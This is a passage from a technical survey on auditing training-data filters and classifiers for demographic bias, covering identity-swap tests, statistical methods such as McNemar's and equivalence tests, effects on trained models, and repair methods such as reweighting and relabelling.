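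The tester should therefore make a control edit to each of the 2,000 seeds and run the filter on those versions too. If the control edits flip 11% of decisions, the filter is unstable in general and the identity swap adds little to the flip rate. If they flip 2%, most of the identity swap's 12% flip rate comes from something specific to that swap.

Control edits have to be about the same size as the edits under test. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. Using a rewritten paragraph as the control for a one-word swap could therefore hide the swap's effect, because the larger edit causes more flips by itself. They matched the share of tokens changed by the control and test edits to within half a percentage point where possible, then reanalysed an earlier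 study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all involving an emotional writing style and none involving gender.

Gender may still have had an effect. The study had only 100 cases, and paraphrasing a medical record can change its meaning slightly, which inflates the control flip rate and makes real effects harder to detect. A filter test would have a similar problem if the control edits introduced awkward phrasing that a quality classifier ought to penalise.

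Running the same document twice is a weaker check than a control edit, such as a paraphrase. In the medical reanalysis, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs did, but only 2 of those 14 showed more change than paraphrasing did. Hassell and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B, a small language model choosing between pairs of answers, changed its verdict on at most 0.4% of repeated runs but on 13.8% to 16.0% of harmless edits. Word lists and most trained classifiers always give the same result for the same document, so repeated runs can't measure how sensitive they are to harmless edits.

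Filters that use a language model as a grader need both checks. In the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the main model gave different results in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs, and the rates for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero eliminated these differences in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial server still gave different results in 2.3% of comparisons.

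Repeated runs that measure noise should use the same server and settings as the main test. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rank emergency patients by urgency, ran 500 cases twice to measure noise, but through a different hosting service from its main test. Its noise estimate may not apply to the main results.

### Small effects and opposite effects

Comparing flip rates is a poor way to detect small effects. Suppose a grader accepts version A of a page with probability $p_A$ and version B with probability $p_B$, and its two decisions are independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the probability of a flip is

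$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p_A(1-p_A) + 2p_B(1-p_B)\big] + (p_A-p_B)^2$$

Half the sum in brackets is the average rate at which two runs of the grader on the same version disagree. The swap's effect on the chance of acceptance enters only as a square. If $p_A$ is 0.55 and $p_B$ is 0.45, two runs on the same version disagree 49.5% of the time, and runs on different versions disagree 50.5% of the time. The 10-point drop in the chance of acceptance raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate no higher than that of repeated runs is weak evidence of fairness. McNemar's test is more useful here because it counts the flips in favour of each version separately.

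McNemar's test doesn't detect changes that cancel out. If 200 of the 2,000 pairs pass only in version A and another 200 pass only in version B, the pass rates are equal and $z$ is zero, even though the filter changed its decision on 20% of the pairs. If matched control edits also flip 20%, the filter is making arbitrary decisions about many pages, whichever group they mention. If the control edits flip only 3%, the filter is reacting to the swap, but in different directions on different pages. For example, it might penalise group A in health articles and group B in fiction, which splitting the results by genre would reveal.

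### Score gaps

Scores can reveal effects that are too small to change many decisions. Yang and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) for "professor" by about 0.5. But the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for these swaps than for paraphrases. The log-odds typically differed between biographies by 15 to 20, so few biographies were close enough to the boundary between the two answers for a shift of 0.5 to change the model's answer.

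For a filter, a small shift in score changes the pass rate by roughly

$$\text{shift} \times \text{density of pages at the threshold}$$

If a swap lowers scores by 0.02 and each 0.01-wide score interval near the threshold contains 1% of all pages, the pass rate falls by about 2 percentage points. If the developers move the threshold to where each interval contains 4% of pages, the same shift lowers the pass rate by about 8 points.

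The tester should report both the average change in score, which shows its direction, and the average size of the change regardless of direction. Any edit moves scores a little, so the second figure needs a control. For each seed, the tester can subtract the size of the change caused by the control edit from the size of the change caused by the swap, then test whether the average difference is above zero. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on the models' probabilities detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed.

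### Pairs that share a template or a seed

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs made from the same template often flip together. Suppose the 2,000 pairs had come from 100 templates, each with 20 pairs of names. In three templates, all 20 pairs passed only in version A. In each of another 90, one pair passed only in version A and one only in version B. The other seven had no flips. The totals are still 150 pairs that passed only in version A and 90 only in version B, but the whole gap comes from three templates.

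Durkalski and colleagues proposed a version of the test for such data. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it to compare patients' answers with their relatives' because each patient and relative had answered several questions. Let $d_k$ be the number of pairs in template $k$ that pass only in version A, minus the number that pass only in version B. When every template has the same number of pairs, the adjusted statistic is

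$$z = \frac{\sum_k d_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}} = \frac{60}{\sqrt{3 \times 20^2}} \approx 1.7$$

This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, whereas the ordinary test gave 3.9. Adding more names to the same three sentences would have raised the ordinary test's result further without adding evidence about any other sentence.

The same applies when a tester makes several versions of one seed document or takes many seeds from one website. To estimate confidence intervals, the tester can repeatedly draw whole templates, seeds or websites at random, with replacement, and measure how much the gap varies, much as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with patients.

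### Many comparisons

An overall gap can come from a small part of the coverage table. This table divides the original 2,000 pairs by genre and length:

| Genre | Length | Pairs | Accepted only in A | Accepted only in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | Under 200 words | 250 | 14 | 13 |
| News | 200 words or more | 250 | 9 | 11 |
| Personal posts | Under 200 words | 500 | 84 | 21 |
| Personal posts | 200 words or more | 500 | 24 | 22 |
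| Shop pages | Under 200 words | 250 | 12 | 14 |
| Shop pages | 200 words or more | 250 | 7 | 9 |

In short personal posts, the gap is 12.6 points. In the other 1,500 pairs, 66 flips favour version A and 69 favour version B. The developers now know where to look for the fault, which they could not have learned from the average gap of 3 points.

But a tester who examines enough cells will find some large gaps by chance. If the swaps had no effect anywhere, testing 360 cells at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a p-value here would have to be below about 0.00014. The gap in short personal posts has a $z$ of about 6.1, which puts its p-value far below that limit.

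Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's but still keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It ranks $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three count as significant, whereas only the first would under Bonferroni's method. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* tested five language models on the same 100 dental questions and compared them in pairs using McNemar's test with Holm's method.

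Both corrections make small effects harder to find, which is a serious drawback when most cells have only 100 pairs. The tester can choose a few main comparisons before running the filter and correct only for those. A surprising gap in any other cell is then a reason to retest it with new seeds.

### Showing that a difference is small

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Suppose a tester makes 100 pairs, of which seven pass only in version A and five only in version B. McNemar's $z$ is about 0.6, far from significant, but the 95% interval for the difference in pass rates runs from −4.8 to 8.8 points, so the swap could be lowering version B's pass rate by nearly 9 points. In the four-patient pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, even four flips in the same direction would have given an exact p-value of 0.125, so the pilot could not have produced a significant result.

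To show that a gap is small, the tester needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the developers must choose a margin, the largest gap they would tolerate. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to rule out a gap larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin in both directions.

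For the 2,000 pairs, the 90% interval is 1.7 to 4.3 points. The two versions count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points, although McNemar's test shows a clear difference between them. They don't count as equivalent with a margin of 2 points. For the test with 100 pairs, the interval is −3.7 to 7.7 points, which can't establish equivalence with either margin.

Some audits compare the estimated gap with a set tolerance without considering an interval around the estimate. Biswas and colleagues, for example, count a model as fair if its estimated gap is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the 100-pair test would pass because its estimated gap is 2 points, even though it has too little data to rule out a gap of 7.

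Medical researchers often use a one-sided version of the method. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested whether screening with AI was less accurate than screening by people alone, using a margin of 5 points fixed in advance. A one-sided test was enough because higher accuracy with AI would not be a problem. A filter test must be two-sided because a gap in either direction puts one of the groups at a disadvantage.

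If a filter's decision flips in 12% of pairs but the two groups' true acceptance rates are equal, a tester needs about 2,600 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, and about 10,300 pairs for the same chance of showing that they are within 1 point. The pairs must also be able to reveal a fault. Yang and colleagues checked this by changing a patient's gender and asking two language models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped 87% and 96% of the time. A filter tester could add an identity term to a copy of the blocklist and confirm that the test detects the change.

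The right margin for differences in acceptance rate depends on how strict the filter is. A difference of 2 percentage points may be tolerable if the filter accepts 90% of pages, but if it accepts only 10%, a loss of 2 points removes a fifth of the text that one group would otherwise have in the training set.

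## Does a gap at the filter reach the trained model, and can it be repaired?

A gap at the filter matters to people only if it changes the trained model. A model trained on less text by or about a group may predict such text less accurately, and may then give worse answers to people who write that way or ask about those subjects. But each of these effects might not occur. For example, the model might learn what it needs about a group from the documents that remain.

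### From missing documents to a changed model

The audits of C4 and other corpora measured only what the filters removed. OpenAI also tested how filtering affected a trained model while preparing the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It trained two copies of an earlier generator with the same settings, one on all the images and one on only those that passed a filter for violence and sex. The filter reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on all the images generated more men than women, and the model trained on the filtered images generated almost only men.

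If the two words were equally common before filtering, "woman" would fall from 50% to 47.8% of their combined mentions, which seems too small a change to explain such lopsided pictures. The filter may have removed certain kinds of images of women at a much higher rate. But OpenAI published no counts for the prompt, so the size of the effect is unclear.

For text, the best evidence comes from Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored every document in C4 with the Perspective toxicity classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They then measured each model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on text about or by different groups.

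The model trained on all of C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Toxicity filtering raised both losses, but the loss for actresses rose more. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

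C4 had already been filtered with its blocklist, so these results show the added effect of a toxicity classifier. Before this extra filtering, the loss was 5.53 on the African American English tweets and 4.77 on the White-aligned ones, so perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on the African American English tweets.

The comparison didn't include models trained on equally small random samples, so some of the damage could come from having less text. But the strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the most likely, so which documents it removed probably mattered too.

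A language filter can also affect groups differently. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, using equal compute and three random seeds per dataset. Models trained only on English captions recognised household objects in 29.9% of photographs from the poorest homes and 62.4% of those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With captions from all languages, machine-translated into English, the gap was 27.4 points.

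Translation accounts for much of the average improvement. Accuracy on all household photographs was 48.5% with English captions only, 48.8% with untranslated captions from all languages, and 50.0% with translated captions. The first two figures are too close to distinguish. On famous landmarks, though, accuracy rose from 43.8% with English captions only to 46.2% with untranslated captions from all languages and 49.5% with translated captions.

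### Changes made while the model writes

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar harm after applying four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three of the methods leave the training data unchanged and act only while the model is writing. One adjusts the model's internal state, another combines its word probabilities with those of a second model, and the third generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

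The method that adjusts the internal state multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. When the researchers increased the strength of the method that combines probabilities, perplexity on African American English went from about three times the White-aligned figure to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

These numbers show how much a biased toxicity model can distort a finished language model, but don't estimate the effect of a data filter. Only the fourth method, which continues training on non-toxic comments, changes the training data, and only after pretraining. The dialect comparison also used the paired tweets from 2020, whose two versions differ in formality as well as dialect.

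Loss and perplexity can also make a large change look small. Suppose a model becomes 100 times less likely to write any particular 100-token passage about an actress. The loss on each passage rises by only

$$\frac{\ln 100}{100} \approx 0.046$$

per token, although such passages have almost vanished from the model's output. Welbl and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for filters on a model's output and warn that the same problem can affect filtered training data. A tester should therefore also read samples of what the model writes.

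Scoring those samples with a toxicity classifier can reintroduce the original bias. Perspective scored some of the most strictly filtered model's continuations above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". With prompts in African American English, that model produced at least one continuation that Perspective rated toxic 22% of the time, compared with 14% for White-aligned prompts. Human raters found similarly low levels of toxicity for both.

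### Other text can fill the gap

A model doesn't always get worse at the subjects a filter removes. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Removing the most toxic 39% of C4 lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2.7%, while removing the 9% rated lowest in quality raised them by 2.5%.

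With quality filtering, answers to biomedical and academic questions improved by 6.1% and 6.4%, even though the quality classifier gives such text some of its lowest scores. Answers to questions about books got 2.2% worse, although the classifier rates books highly.

In a separate test on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, Longpre and colleagues removed all the academic sources, and scores on academic questions rose slightly. Removing the general web pages instead lowered those scores by 5.9%. They suggest that general web text covers much of the same material as the academic sources.

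Such substitution probably works less well for dialect. A fact from a research paper may appear on many other pages, but habitual "be" appears mostly in writing by people who use it. The experiments didn't compare social groups, so they don't show whether this is true.

### Training matched models

A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their data came from the original filter or the repaired one. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe how to run such an experiment without repeating the whole of pretraining. They start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and repeat the next stretch of training with some documents replaced. Their method could test the deletion of "lesbian" from a blocklist as follows:

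1. Take a checkpoint of an openly documented model, its optimizer state (the running averages that shape each update) and the documents it saw next.
2. Replace some of those documents with pages that only the repaired filter accepts, keeping the number of tokens the same.
3. Make another version with the same number of replacements, using random pages that both filters accept. This controls for the act of replacing documents.
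4. Train from the checkpoint on every version several times, with the same learning rate and document order.
5. Compare the models on text that neither filter has screened, including posts by lesbians and similar posts by other women.

The repeated runs are necessary because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they retrained on identical data. They attribute this to the way training spreads calculations across many processors. They ran each version three or five times.

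The comparison posts by other women help separate the repair's specific effect from a general improvement. Suppose the repair lowers the loss on posts by lesbians from 3.20 to 3.12 and the loss on the comparison posts from 3.00 to 2.99. The specific benefit is

$$(3.20-3.12)-(3.00-2.99)=0.07$$

If the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.02 across identical runs, the benefit estimated from five runs of each model has a standard error of about 0.013, so chance is unlikely to explain a benefit of 0.07.

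Nadkarni and colleagues used the method to study facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They first replaced the documents that mentioned both names in a fact the model had just learned, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the data in that stretch. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed at least 30 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. It fell to the baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, between 17% and 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

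A realistic filter repair may be much smaller than any of these interventions. The C4 blocklist removed about 166,000 documents in the African American English category, and restoring them would add about 0.05% to the final corpus. The smallest replacement by Nadkarni and colleagues was about ten times that share. A tester could insert extra dialect documents to make an effect easier to detect, but the result would overstate the repair's actual effect.

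The retraining was also short, at 150 steps for the larger model and 500 for the smaller one. An effect that builds up slowly might not appear in so few steps, and one that does appear might disappear with further training. Only complete training runs with each filter would show how the finished models differ.

### Audit scores and usefulness in training

Developers might be able to skip retraining if good audit results reliably meant better training data. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) tested this with examples that a language model wrote in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The examples covered two tasks, classifying news topics and judging sentiment, which made eight combinations of task and language. Five selection methods each chose 64 examples per combination. The researchers then trained a small classifier on those and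 64 real examples.

The researchers' own selector produced the cleanest data, with a judge model accepting 90.4% of its labels, compared with 76.7% for the first 64 examples taken without selection. But classifiers trained on the selector's data had an average F1 score of 0.163, slightly below the 0.167 from the unselected examples. A simpler method that ranked examples by judged quality scored 0.202. Within each combination, the correlation between label correctness and F1 averaged 0.04.

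One of the audit measures resembled a swap test. It changed the topic or sentiment of an example and checked whether a classifier changed its label to match. Its correlation with F1 across the five selectors was −0.20.

The experiment is too small to show that audits are useless. It used a single random seed, and in three of the eight combinations most of the classifiers collapsed to the same score. Without those three, the correlation between the selectors' average label correctness and average F1 was 0.50, but with only five selectors that figure isn't reliable either. The selectors also chose examples for small classifiers rather than web pages for pretraining. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest filtered pretraining could have the same problem, but didn't test it.

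Accepting more text from a disadvantaged group could make the model worse overall, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives some reason to think this harm shrinks as computing power grows. On a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a billion-parameter model eventually reached a lower loss without filtering than with any of five filters, including an English filter that kept only 28% of the text. For a 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filters still gave a lower loss than the unfiltered data after 100 billion tokens of training.

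Larger collections of text need far more training before using them unfiltered gives the best results. For 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, the researchers predict that this will happen at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest recent training runs. They measured loss on C4, educational pages and synthetic text, so the results don't show whether any social group benefits. The safety reasons for filtering toxic text also still apply.

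At smaller scales, filtering still helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that its method significantly improved the scores of Gemma 3 models on eight tasks compared with random selection, with 172 billion training tokens in each case. Such gains may come from discarding junk rather than from selecting pages that resemble good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that filtering with a quality classifier improves benchmark scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting the high-quality text the classifier used as its example. If most of the benefit comes from discarding junk, a developer could accept more ordinary writing in a minority dialect and lose little of that benefit.

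### Repairing lists and thresholds

Deleting a term from a blocklist is the easiest repair, and it stops every flip that the term caused. It also lets some unwanted pages back in, since most of the removed "lesbian" pages that Dodge and colleagues read were the kind the list was meant to catch. Many of those might stay out anyway because they contain another listed word. Before deleting a term, developers can find the pages where it is the only match and read a random hundred of them. The retraining experiments above changed whole filters, so we can't tell from them how much deleting one term would change a model.

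Loosening a classifier's threshold has a broader effect. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that loosening the training-data filters gave the developers more data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but it also exposes the model to more sexual images during training. OpenAI used later safeguards as well, such as having ChatGPT refuse certain requests.

A separate threshold for each group can cancel a fixed penalty, such as 0.4 points off every German page, but it can't repair a classifier that scores a group too low in health articles and too high in fiction. The pipeline must also identify each page's group, which is easier for languages than for dialects because pipelines already sort pages by language. If only 40% of the pages labelled African American English are in that variety, and a lower threshold admits 1,000 more labelled pages in the same proportions, 600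 of them won't be in African American English.

### Repairing the classifier

Training a classifier on swapped pairs teaches it that an identity word shouldn't affect the label. The developer copies each training example, changes the identity word and keeps the label. Logit pairing instead adds a penalty for every pair $x$ and $x'$:

$$\lambda\,|g(x)-g(x')|$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the classifier give the versions more similar scores. Asymmetric pairs cause errors with either method, for example by teaching the classifier that "white power" is as harmless as "Black power". In Garg and colleagues' test, logit pairing made the classifier miss more toxic comments overall.

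Developers can also add harmless text about the affected groups, which made error rates more equal in Dixon and colleagues' test. This way, they don't have to decide whether each swap preserves the meaning, but they need to find suitable text for every group.

Automatic methods for removing bias have a mixed record. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several on a classifier trained on 86,000 labelled tweets. One method trains a second model on dialect alone and trains the main classifier to rely less on the same clues. Another keeps only the third of the training examples that are hardest for the classifier to learn.

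The researchers compared these methods with relabelling. They used GPT-3 to translate African American English tweets with a "toxic" label into White-aligned English. If a classifier classified the translation as non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

| Training method | Harmless African American English tweets flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Gap between authors |
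| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Discouraging dialect clues | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

The last three columns come from 12,000 tweets whose authors had stated their race. Relabelling closed about a third of the gap between authors, while the two automatic methods hardly changed it. Relabelling also lowered F1 from 92.3% to 91.6%, but the test set's labels are probably biased too, so some of that apparent loss may be an improvement.

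The automatic methods did better with individual words. Training on the hardest third of the training examples cut false alarms for harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim" from 10.2% to 6.3%, without reducing overall accuracy. A method that discouraged reliance on a list of trigger words cut false alarms for swear words from 65% to 45%, but it lowered accuracy by almost 4 points and slightly increased false alarms for the neutral identity words.

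The machine translation used for relabelling can change more than the dialect. In three of the four examples that Zhou and colleagues print, GPT-3 also removed a swear word or slur, so some of the benefit may come from teaching the classifier to tolerate swearing. The researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of the new labels, and they recommend that people who speak the dialect do the labelling instead. That would cost more, but it would avoid depending on GPT-3's translations.

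### Keeping or reweighting the documents

Developers can also leave the filter alone and give more weight to the underrepresented documents that pass it. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, then gave each remaining image the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection, the image counts four times. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of recognising broad kinds of image. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. For the prompts that had shown bias, the retrained model's pictures were much more like the unfiltered model's.

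Reweighting can't bring back the removed content. In C4, giving each remaining document in the African American English category a weight of about 1.6 would restore the category's original ratio to White-aligned English. But none of those documents contains a word on the blocklist, so the model would train on more of the dialect, but not on the reclaimed slur that some speakers use.

Tagging avoids that loss because the developer keeps the document and adds a label such as "toxic". The model can learn from the text and later write in the style of documents without the label. This might preserve its ability to recognise toxicity, which Longpre and colleagues found was weaker in models trained on toxicity-filtered data. None of these experiments measured how tagging affects minority groups. If a biased classifier assigns the tags, the blog post about moving house could be labelled "toxic" because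 it contains "lesbian". When the model is later used to write non-toxic text, it might avoid the word, much as the steered versions of GPT-2 avoided minority identities.

If a filter is biased toward English, developers can translate all captions into English before filtering, as *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes. The filter then scores every caption in the same language, but this requires machine-translating the whole pool, including captions that the filter will reject.

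Pouget and colleagues moved the language filter to the end of training. Removing the filter altogether and translating the captions had lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test dominated by Western images, from 70.4% to 68.2%. But models trained first on captions from all languages and then briefly on English ones could match or beat the English-only models on the standard tests, and still did better on images from around the world. Models that started with English captions remained worse on the worldwide images even after further training on global data.

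## What does a passing result prove?

Suppose a tester randomly samples 1,000 web pages from those that reach a quality classifier and contain the word "straight", replaces that word with "lesbian", and finds that the classifier's decision never changes. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that this swap would change the decision of this version of the classifier on fewer than about 0.3% of such pages.

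If the true flip rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.3% and smaller for any higher rate. A filter with a higher flip rate would therefore pass by luck less than one time in twenty. But a rate just under 0.3% still means almost 3 million flips in a billion documents. With no flips in $n$ pairs, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about 3 million pairs to show that a filter flips on fewer than one document in a million. Two flips among the 1,000 pairs would raise the limit to about 0.6%.

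The gap between the two versions' pass rates can't exceed the flip rate, so a clean result also meets any equivalence margin above 0.3 percentage points. But for a strict filter that accepts only 1% of pages, a 0.3-point gap would still be a large loss.

If the 1,000 pairs came from 100 templates, and pairs from the same template always flipped together, the upper limit on the flip rate would be about 3%. The limit is also looser for any one kind of page. If only 40 of the 1,000 pages were personal posts, zero flips among them would rule out only flip rates above about 7% for such posts.

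Combinations of attributes are even harder to cover. *GenFair* (2025), which describes a method for generating fairness tests for language models, gives "elderly, immigrant, nonbinary, low income" as a combination its tests may expose too rarely. Six attributes with five values each make 15,625 combinations, and 1,000 pairs can include at most 2,000 of them.

### No flips, but unequal pass rates

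Even a filter that never flips can accept far more of one group's text than another's. Suppose a filter ignores identity completely and accepts 70% of news articles and 30% of forum posts. Group A's text is 80% news and 20% forum posts, and group B's is the reverse. The pass rates are

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 70\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 38\%$$

No identity swap changes any decision, because swapping a word doesn't turn a forum post into a news article.

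Whether the filter wrongly rejects more of group B's text depends on how many pages deserve to pass. The table compares two possibilities, assuming that every page the filter accepts deserves to pass.

| | 70% of news and 30% of forum posts deserve to pass | 70% of both deserve to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | 0% | 0% |
| Pass-rate gap | 24 points | 24 points |
| Group A's deserving pages rejected | 0% | 11% |
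| Group B's deserving pages rejected | 0% | 46% |

The swap test and the pass rates are the same in both columns, so neither can show which one describes the real filter.

In their survey of fairness testing, Chen and colleagues call equal pass rates "statistical parity" and equal acceptance of deserving cases "equal opportunity". They note that it can be impossible to satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. In the first column, a developer could raise group B's pass rate to 62% by accepting 60% of its forum posts while still accepting 30% of group A's. That would achieve statistical parity. But at least 30% of forum posts would then flip if only the group changed, and half of group B's accepted forum posts would not deserve to pass.

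### When is the gap a fault?

A developer could defend the filter by pointing out that forums contain a lot of spam, one-line replies and repeated text. Training on those pages uses computing time that could go to better ones. Accepting more of them wouldn't necessarily help group B either. Many of the C4 documents that a classifier labelled as African American English were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which teach a model little about how anyone speaks.

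On the other side, "quality" often means similarity to a reference collection that somebody chose. Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3-style quality scores had almost no relation to examiners' marks, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored a tea review higher once it sounded like Wikipedia. If people write a dialect mainly on forums, a filter that rejects most forum posts also removes most of the dialect, and news articles can't replace it. The difference in genres may come from unequal access to publishing. A group with few newspapers of its own will have less news in its share of the web, however well its members write.

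The developer can settle the factual part of this disagreement by having people read a random sample from each genre without seeing the filter's decisions. If they find that 30% of the forum posts serve the filter's stated purpose, the first column is about right, but if they find 70%, the filter is at fault.

The readers can't settle whether the filter's purpose is good. A developer who wants only encyclopedic prose can correctly reject almost every forum post. That may suit a model that answers medical exam questions, but it is hard to justify for a chatbot that is supposed to understand everyone who writes to it. Training matched models with and without the rejected posts would show how much the stricter filter worsens the model's performance for each group.

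### Untested proxies and familiar test cases

Developers sometimes try to prevent bias by hiding group information from a model. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and say its main weakness is that it ignores other features correlated with the group. Suppose a developer replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before a quality classifier scores the page. Swapping "straight" for "lesbian" now has no effect, so the classifier passes the test. But it can still give the blog post about moving house a lower score because of "my wife", the name of a Pride event or a link to a lesbian forum.

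The web address is another proxy that tests of the text will miss. The Olmo 3 pipeline rejects some pages because of words in their addresses, and editing the body of a page does not change its address. To cover that step, a tester has to edit the address too or check the list of banned fragments directly.

Repairs often work only for the words on the developers' list. *FairnessNLP*, a student project by Eaton, Ko and Tang (2021), tested a method that removes gender information from a model's internal representation of a sentence. Afterwards, adding "male" or "female" to a tweet no longer changed the model's sentiment rating, but adding "masculine" or "feminine" sometimes did. The students think this is because the method's word list included the first pair but not the second. The model would have passed a test suite that used the same list.

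Repeated attempts also weaken the statistical claim. A filter with a true flip rate of 0.5% has about a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 pairs without a flip. If a developer tries 100 such filters, each flipping on a different random set of pages, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. Real revisions of a filter are more alike than that, so the chance is usually lower. But the 0.3% limit no longer holds for a filter that the developer picked because it passed. A valid limit requires new pairs that were not used in that choice.

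### Certificates

A page containing 20 words with five acceptable substitutes each has $6^{20}$ possible versions, or more than 3 quadrillion, which is too many to test one by one. Formal certification uses a mathematical argument to cover every version in a defined set at once.

If a blocklist matches whole words, and neither "straight" nor "lesbian" appears in any of its entries, swapping those words can't change the list's decision on any page. The developer can prove this by searching the list, without making any test pairs.

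A neural classifier requires more work. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. One method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the lists for a word and all its permitted substitutes, then calculates the highest and lowest scores the network could give to anything inside the boxes. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, no permitted substitution can flip the decision. The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, so the method may fail to certify a page that no permitted substitution would flip.

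Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, used this method to train a toxicity classifier for online comments. The permitted substitutions were mostly synonyms. "Girl" could become "girls" or "women", but not "boy". The researchers then trained another version that also allowed gender swaps, such as "he" for "she".

| Training | Ranking accuracy | Correct under every permitted substitution | Group gap in false alarms | Group gap in toxic comments caught |
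| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.957 | 27.0% | 0.197 | 0.311 |
| Certified for synonyms | 0.913 | 93.4% | 0.005 | 0.179 |
| Certified for synonyms and gender swaps | 0.947 | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.175 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Each group gap is the sum of the differences between each group's rate and the overall rate, as in Dixon and colleagues' measure.

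Training for robustness to synonym swaps lowered ranking accuracy by 4.4 points and made the group gaps much smaller, although its guarantee didn't cover swapping "boy" for "girl". Including gender swaps restored most of the lost accuracy but raised the total of the two gaps from 0.184 to 0.237. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest the added word list helped only with comments about men and women, because it had no words for sexual orientation or non-binary people. A guarantee for one kind of swap can therefore come with worse results for groups it doesn't cover.

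As with ordinary invariance tests, a certificate and small group gaps are useful only alongside evidence that the filter still rejects what it should.

Ma, Wang and Liu (2020) avoid retraining in *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models*. Their software finds nouns that refer to people and either replaces them, as in "actor" to "actress", or puts a descriptive word in front of them. It then discards sentences that don't read fluently. In tests of several language classifiers, it found 2,874 inputs whose predictions changed when the group changed, 441 of them on commercial services.

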